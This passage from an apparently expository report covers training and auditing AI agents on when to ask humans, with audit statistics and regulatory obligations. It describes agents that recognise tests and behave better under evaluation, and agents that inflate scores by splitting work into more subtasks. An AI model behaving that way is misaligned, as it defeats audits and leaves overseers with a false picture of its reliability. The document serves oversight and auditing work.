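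The trainer can get such labels by saving the state of the work just before the question and rerunning the agent from there with the question tool switched off. One rerun gives a noisy but usable label for a Brier reward, because the errors average out over many tasks. Estimating *p* for a single decision takes far more reruns. If 70% of 50 reruns succeed, the margin of error is about 13 points, and with six reruns it would be about 37.

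*CaRT* (2025) teaches agents to recognize when they have enough information. It cuts each recorded conversation off after every question and measures how often the model solves the problem from there in 50 reruns. If a question raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, *CaRT* generates a second version of the conversation with a less useful question, after which the success rate stays below 30%. The model trains on both versions, so it sees two similar conversations, one in which it should stop asking and one in which it should continue.

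Rerunning every decision is expensive. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, predict the value of each decision and rerun only a random sample, once with the action the agent chose and once with an alternative. They then correct the prediction:

estimated value = prediction + (observed value − prediction) / chance of a rerun

Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the true value is 1, and the chance of a rerun is 25%. A quarter of the time the estimate is 0.2 + 0.8/0.25 = 3.4, and otherwise it stays at 0.2. These average to the true value of 1, although each estimate is far off. On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, this method produced correct, fully supported answers about 4 percentage points more often than a method that used the same number of reruns without the correction. Meng and colleagues studied decisions about searching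 and reading, but the same comparison would work for deciding whether to ask a human or carry on alone.

Reruns also require a test environment that the trainer can restore exactly, so the trainer can't rerun a job once the agent has emailed a customer.

Some agents ask so rarely that there are almost no examples of asking to compare. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) addresses this problem for tools such as calculators by forcing the model to use the tool at a plausible moment and comparing the results. A trainer could force a question the same way. To check whether questions are needed, the trainer can also train a second agent that can't ask. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025), such an agent, which had to fetch household objects, did little better than picking an object of the right type at random.

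### Credit for a question deep in the tree

The effect of a good question is harder to detect when the agent asks it deep in an execution tree. Suppose an answer raises a leaf's chance of success from 50% to 95%, and the rest of the task succeeds half the time. The whole task's chance of success then rises from 25% to 47.5%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, a trainer would need about six runs with the answer and six without when scoring the leaf, but about 35 of each when scoring the whole task.

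Scoring each leaf separately takes much less compute than rerunning the whole task, but it misses benefits elsewhere in the tree. If four subagents need to know which storage method the team wants to keep, one answer helps all four, but the subagent that asked gets credit only for its own success. A sensible compromise is to use leaf scores for most questions and rerun the whole task for a sample of those that affect several branches.

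### Practising on simulated users

Training takes far more answers than real people could give, so the agent usually practises on a language model playing the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such models with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely objected to mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7.

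Training an assistant with an unrealistic simulated user may not help it with real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small chat assistants with different user simulators and tested them with 283 people. The assistant trained with an ordinary model playing the user beat the untrained assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The one trained with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. In a separate automated test, the two trained assistants did about equally well on coding and maths, so the choice of simulator may matter less for a coding agent.

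The main danger in training an agent to ask is that it learns the wrong *q*, the probability that asking leads to a correct result. If the simulated human is always right and training penalizes a question a tenth as much as an error, the agent learns to ask whenever *p*, its probability of being right without asking, is below 90%. If real answers lead to a correct result only 70% of the time, the threshold should be 60%, and the agent will ask needlessly when *p* is between 60% and 90%.

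Human reliability also changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier work on learning to defer treats it as fixed. Their method uses a record of the expert's recent results to predict how reliable the next answer will be. An agent would need a similar record, or a simulated user who sometimes doesn't know the answer and becomes less careful as the number of questions grows.

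### Estimates that go out of date

Training for *p* has to continue as models improve. Suppose an agent learned to ask about a kind of subtask that it got right half the time, and its successor gets that kind right 92% of the time. With the losses in the earlier example, where the threshold is 85%, the successor should act. If it still asks, each question has an expected loss of 15, compared with 8 for acting.

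Signals from inside the model can go out of date even faster. Hathidara found that, before training, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Training made the model much more certain of its tokens, including at steps that led to failure. On two of the three benchmarks, this signal then ranked failures above successes more often than not, so an escalation rule based on it would have started asking at the wrong times.

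Shaikh proves that the upper bound on the loss from imperfect estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled runs, so halving that bound takes four times as many runs. New labels are hard to collect, which is a reason to use each new model's ordinary test runs as labels, provided the agent had no help in them.

The labels for success should come from the newest model, but the judge of its questions should stay fixed during training. When Li and colleagues let the model in training judge the value of its own questions, instead of using an unchanged copy, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

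The threshold for asking can be set by a rule outside the model. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes training an agent to seek support from adding a rule that decides when it should, and tests such a rule on models that already have much of this training. A company can change the rule in minutes when its staff get busier, but every new model needs a new estimate of *p*.

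## Auditing whether an agent asks when it should

A company that has trained an agent to ask, or set a threshold for asking, still has to check how well the agent asks in practice. Needless escalations are fairly easy to look for, because every question leaves a record and takes up somebody's time. A missed escalation leaves only a finished subtask that looks like all the others. An auditor therefore has to examine decisions the agent made alone, even if every question it asked was sensible.

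Reviewers should judge each decision about whether to ask by what the agent could have known at the time, preferably before they learn how it turned out. As Trinh and colleagues point out, a benchmark that scores only results gives the same mark to an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly and an agent that asks about it. But a correct guess is still a missed escalation if asking had the lower expected loss, and a wrong result isn't a missed escalation if the agent had good reason to be confident or if no human could have helped.

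### What to log

At every node of the execution tree, the log should contain the options, the success estimate, the assumed costs, the choice and the outcome. For the agent that writes the fix for the settings bug, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options considered | Keep the first storage method, keep the second, or ask the developer |
| Success estimate | *p* = 60% |
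| Costs assumed | *L* = 100, *c* = 12, *q* = 100% |
| Choice | Kept the first method without asking |
| Outcome | The developer reversed the change two days later |

The threshold here is 88%, so by its own figures the agent should have asked. Software can check every logged decision for this kind of error. A reviewer has to find the cases where *p* itself was too high, or where the agent never detected that it had a choice.

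The software should save *p* before anyone knows the outcome. The agent supplies the list of options and may leave some out, so the software should also record what it can observe directly, such as which files the agent opened and whether it had a question tool. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, flags logs that cover only a sample of events and logs not linked to a system version. Either fault would spoil this audit, because the auditor needs to sample from the full list of decisions and know which model made each one.

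Ordinary logs rarely record this much. Under a security standard from OWASP, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), logs should record the approver's identity, the time, the action's details and the outcome. This works for actions a human approved, but when an agent fails to escalate, there is no approver to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more generally that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures of delegation and oversight.

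### How many decisions to check

An auditor can check a random sample of *n* decisions that the agent took alone for missed escalations. If 1% of all such decisions were missed escalations, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. An auditor who finds none in 299 decisions can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after finding none is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions.

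Even with a rate below 1%, an agent that takes 10,000 decisions a day could be missing nearly 100 escalations a day. If the auditor finds one missed escalation among the 299 sampled decisions, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take a sample of 473 with no more than one missed escalation. The auditor has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding decisions until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

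The calculation is also valid only if the decisions are independent. If the 299 come from only 30 execution trees, and decisions within each tree tend to be right or wrong together, the sample may give little more information than 30 independent decisions. A clean sample of 30 only puts the rate below 9.5%. Taking one decision from each of 299 trees avoids the problem, but large trees then need extra weight because they contain more decisions.

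An audit's result also depends on what counts as a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe that every tool call contains an implicit choice not to escalate. If an agent makes one bad guess in a subtask of fifty tool calls, its error rate is 2% by tool call and 100% by subtask. The subtask seems the better unit, with the reviewer looking for any point where the agent should have asked.

### Checking risky decisions more often

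Random sampling spends most of the reviewers' time on harmless decisions. Suppose that an agent took 10,000 decisions alone, of which 500 were risky, for example because they were hard to undo. It missed 50 escalations among the risky decisions and 19 among the rest, a true rate of 0.69%. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 risky decisions. The auditor could instead review 150 from each group, and might find this:

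| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Missed escalations found | Decisions each review stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 150 | 15 | 3.3 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 150 | 0 | 63.3 | 0 |

The raw share of missed escalations, 15 out of 300, is 5%, which is far too high an estimate because the sample overrepresents risky decisions. Weighting each finding by the number of decisions it represents gives 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. A single missed escalation in the ordinary group would have raised the estimate to 1.1%. Estimates made this way are right on average, and their standard error is 0.36 percentage points, compared with 0.47 for a random sample of 300.

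The gain is much larger when the auditor is estimating the loss from missed escalations. If each one causes an avoidable loss of 1,000 in the risky group and 10 in the other, nearly all the loss comes from the risky group. The standard error of the estimated loss is then about 20% of the true loss, compared with about 80% for the random sample.

The auditor must give every decision some chance of being selected, because weighting can't correct for a group that was never sampled. The auditor also shouldn't use the agent's own *p* to pick risky cases, because a confidently wrong agent gives a high *p* to the decisions that most need review. Better signs of risk are the size of *L*, whether the action is reversible, and whether a second run of the same subtask made a different choice.

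### Confidence, coverage and cost

With enough reviewed decisions, the auditor can draw a calibration curve, which plots the observed success rate against the stated *p*. The auditor should draw a separate curve for each depth in the tree, because errors at different depths can cancel out in a combined curve. Suppose the agent gave each of a set of results an 80% chance of being correct, and 80% of them were. If half came from near the root, where 92% were correct, and half from the deepest leaves, where 68% were, the agent is underconfident near the root and overconfident at the deepest leaves. The errors that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found in GPT-5-mini cancelled out in a similar way across types of case, with the largest underestimate on loan applications and the largest overestimate on the moderation of comments.

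A separate curve for each depth requires a lot of data. About 100 results at a stated confidence of 80% give a margin of error of 8 points, so five confidence levels at four depths would take some 2,000 results. Results that a human helped with don't count, for the same reason that they make bad training labels. Since the agent asks mostly when *p* is low, the auditor has to fill in the lower end of each curve by rerunning escalated subtasks without the question tool.

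A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes with the share of work the agent does alone. To draw it, the auditor ranks subtasks by *p* and calculates what the error rate would be if the agent acted alone on the top half, then the top 70%, and so on. The table uses invented results for 1,000 subtasks, with the earlier values of *L* = 100, *c* = 10 and *q* = 95%, so each question has an expected loss of 15.

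| Share done alone | Errors | Error rate | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2% | 8,500 |
| 70% | 28 | 4% | 7,300 |
| 90% | 81 | 9% | 9,600 |
| 100% | 130 | 13% | 13,000 |

An agent's error rate means little without its coverage. At 90% coverage the error rate is 9%, which is below the 15% threshold for asking. But the 200 subtasks added by going from 70% to 90% coverage include 53 errors, a rate of 26.5%, and the agent should ask about most of those subtasks. If *p* were unrelated to the agent's errors, the error rate would be 13% at every level of coverage.

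To get a single overall score, the auditor can add up the avoidable losses. A missed escalation adds (*q* − *p*)*L* − *c*, using the best available estimate of *p*, and a needless escalation adds *c* − (*q* − *p*)*L*. One unasked question about deleting a database can therefore outweigh hundreds of unasked questions about file names. The score's accuracy depends on the estimates of *L* and *c*, so the auditor should repeat the calculation with other plausible values and see whether the verdict changes.

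### Planted gaps and replays

Reviewing real decisions is slow, and reviewers may not know what information was missing. In a planted-gap test, the auditor knows what is missing because they removed it. HiL-Bench is the obvious model for such a test, and its rules for a fair gap also work for a company's own tasks. Among other things, Trinh and colleagues require that a gap be plausible in practice, have a single correct answer, and not reveal the answer to another gap. Each task went through five or six rounds of human review. They also kept the model that plays the human fixed, so scores from different dates are comparable.

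An audit should also include complete versions of the same tasks, to count needless questions. It should place some gaps deep in the task tree, to test whether a subagent's question reaches the user. The audit measures only the share of gaps that the agent asks about, so the auditor has to estimate separately how common gaps are. If 5% of real subtasks have a gap and the agent misses a tenth of those, it fails to ask when it should on 0.5% of its subtasks.

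An auditor can test whether a question mattered by restoring the work to the moment the agent asked it, giving a different answer, and letting the agent continue. In the settings-bug example, the human originally told the agent to keep the first storage method. Suppose the auditor runs ten replays in which the reply names the second method instead. If the agent builds on the second method in nine of them, the answer clearly controls the work. If it keeps the first method whatever the reply, it is ignoring the human, and the question was useless even though it was about the right thing.

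The same technique works on decisions the agent made alone. The auditor inserts the missing fact where the agent guessed and compares the results. Agents vary from run to run, so the auditor also needs several replays with nothing changed. If six of ten unchanged replays succeed and seven of ten succeed with the fact, there is no evidence that the fact helped.

### What conformal methods guarantee

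Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on how often it fails. Suppose a company runs the agent without a question tool and collects 99 subtasks that the agent got wrong. The 95th-lowest stated *p* among them is 0.93, so the company requires the agent to ask whenever *p* is 0.93 or less.

If the next subtask that the agent would get wrong on its own comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the agent has at most a 5% chance of acting on that subtask without asking. On average, the agent will therefore ask about at least 95% of the subtasks it would otherwise get wrong.

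This guarantee holds even if *p* is badly calibrated, but an agent with a poor *p* has to ask more questions. If *p* carries no information, the agent has to ask about roughly 95% of *all* its subtasks. The guarantee is an average over the sets of cases the company might have collected. For any particular set of 99 cases, the true figure typically differs from 95% by about two points.

The average can hide bad results on one kind of work. An agent could ask about 99% of its errors in page layout and 60% of its errors in payments, and still meet the target if layout errors are common enough. A company that cares about payments needs a separate threshold for payments, based only on payment errors.

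The guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the old ones, for instance after a model update or when users bring a new type of task. It can also fail if the agent checks *p* at every step and acts the first time it exceeds 0.93, since a failing run with twenty readings has twenty chances to produce a high one. Setting the threshold from the highest reading in each past run would fix that. The limit applies to errors, including some that no human could have prevented, rather than to missed escalations.

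### How an audit can mislead

Reviewers don't catch every missed escalation. If they catch only 40%, about the share of hidden defects that developers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, finding none in a sample of 299 decisions only puts the true rate below 2.5%. To put it below 1%, they would have to find none in 748. The auditor can estimate the reviewers' detection rate by adding known missed escalations to their queue. If reviewers also wrongly flag 1% of good decisions, 299 good decisions will produce about three flags, so a second reviewer should check every flag.

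An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that leading models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and that some behave better when they do. A model can presumably also recognise a test without writing so, so a reasoning record that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. An agent could therefore ask about nearly every gap planted in an audit, then guess when it meets gaps in ordinary work. Some test designs are easy to recognise. For example, the simulated human in HiL-Bench gives every off-target question the same stock reply, which a real colleague would not do.

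Sampling real decisions avoids most of this problem, because ordinary work contains no test to recognise. The auditor can also compare the results of the two methods. If the agent asks about 95% of planted gaps but only 60% of the gaps reviewers find in real work, it may be recognising the test, or real gaps may be harder to notice. Planting gaps in copies of recent real jobs would help tell these explanations apart.

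A score becomes less informative once developers train on it or advertise it. Trinh and colleagues keep some of their tasks private for this reason, and an auditor should be suspicious of an agent that does much better on the public ones. Splitting work into more subtasks can also improve a score without improving the agent's behaviour. An agent that misses 10 escalations in 1,000 subtasks has a miss rate of 1%. If it splits the same work into 5,000 subtasks and still misses 10, the rate falls to 0.2%, although the user is no better off. Reporting the avoidable loss per original request prevents this.

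An audit covers only one version of the agent. Even models from the same family can have very different escalation thresholds, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a model's threshold was largely independent of its confidence. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy but escalated readily, while GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy in most conditions and still tended to act. The auditor therefore has to measure both threshold and confidence again after every update, because the 299 decisions from the old model can't establish how the new one behaves. A quick check is to run the new model from a few hundred saved decision points. If the old model asked at 30% of 200 points and the new one asks at 20%, the difference is probably not due to chance, and a full audit should follow.

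### What Article 14 and the White House accord require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, that article of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

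These are all things a human must be able to do, and nothing in the article requires the system to ask. The closest provision is a fixed permission rule for remote biometric identification, which does not depend on *p*. With some exceptions, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duty arguably reaches further. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human would technically comply with Article 14 but defeat its purpose, so whatever decides when to involve the human has to be well calibrated. This reading seems sensible, since people can't oversee a guess they never hear about, but Article 14 doesn't state it.

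A provider could probably meet the Act's duty to keep logs without recording *p* or any choice at a single node. The European Commission's *Article 12* page requires automatic logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific contents only for biometric identification. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act never defines "traceability" and treats a pipeline of several services and a model as one system. More detailed requirements may come from a European standard on logging, whose draft was open for public comment until August 2026. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a log can meet the recording duty and still not show that effective oversight was possible.

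None of these duties applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028, according to *Agentic process evidence*. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor must assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The controls cover models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from accessing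 technical systems in unintended ways.

That list doesn't include asking a human. An auditor could still cover some failures to ask, because an agent that enters a system without permission has often also failed to ask for it. But an agent that guesses which storage method a team wants, instead of asking, would be out of scope under any natural reading of the list.

The accord is also voluntary, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), who runs a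 firm that sells such audits, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence means. The objection is sound, because two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits.

Bank supervisors may begin such audits sooner. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the US, has given its examiners a framework that covers human involvement, testing and audit records for AI agents. It suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. A basic agent that can start payments may therefore need more oversight than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A threshold that rises with *L* follows the same reasoning, but the framework gives examiners considerations rather than a rule for when an agent must ask.
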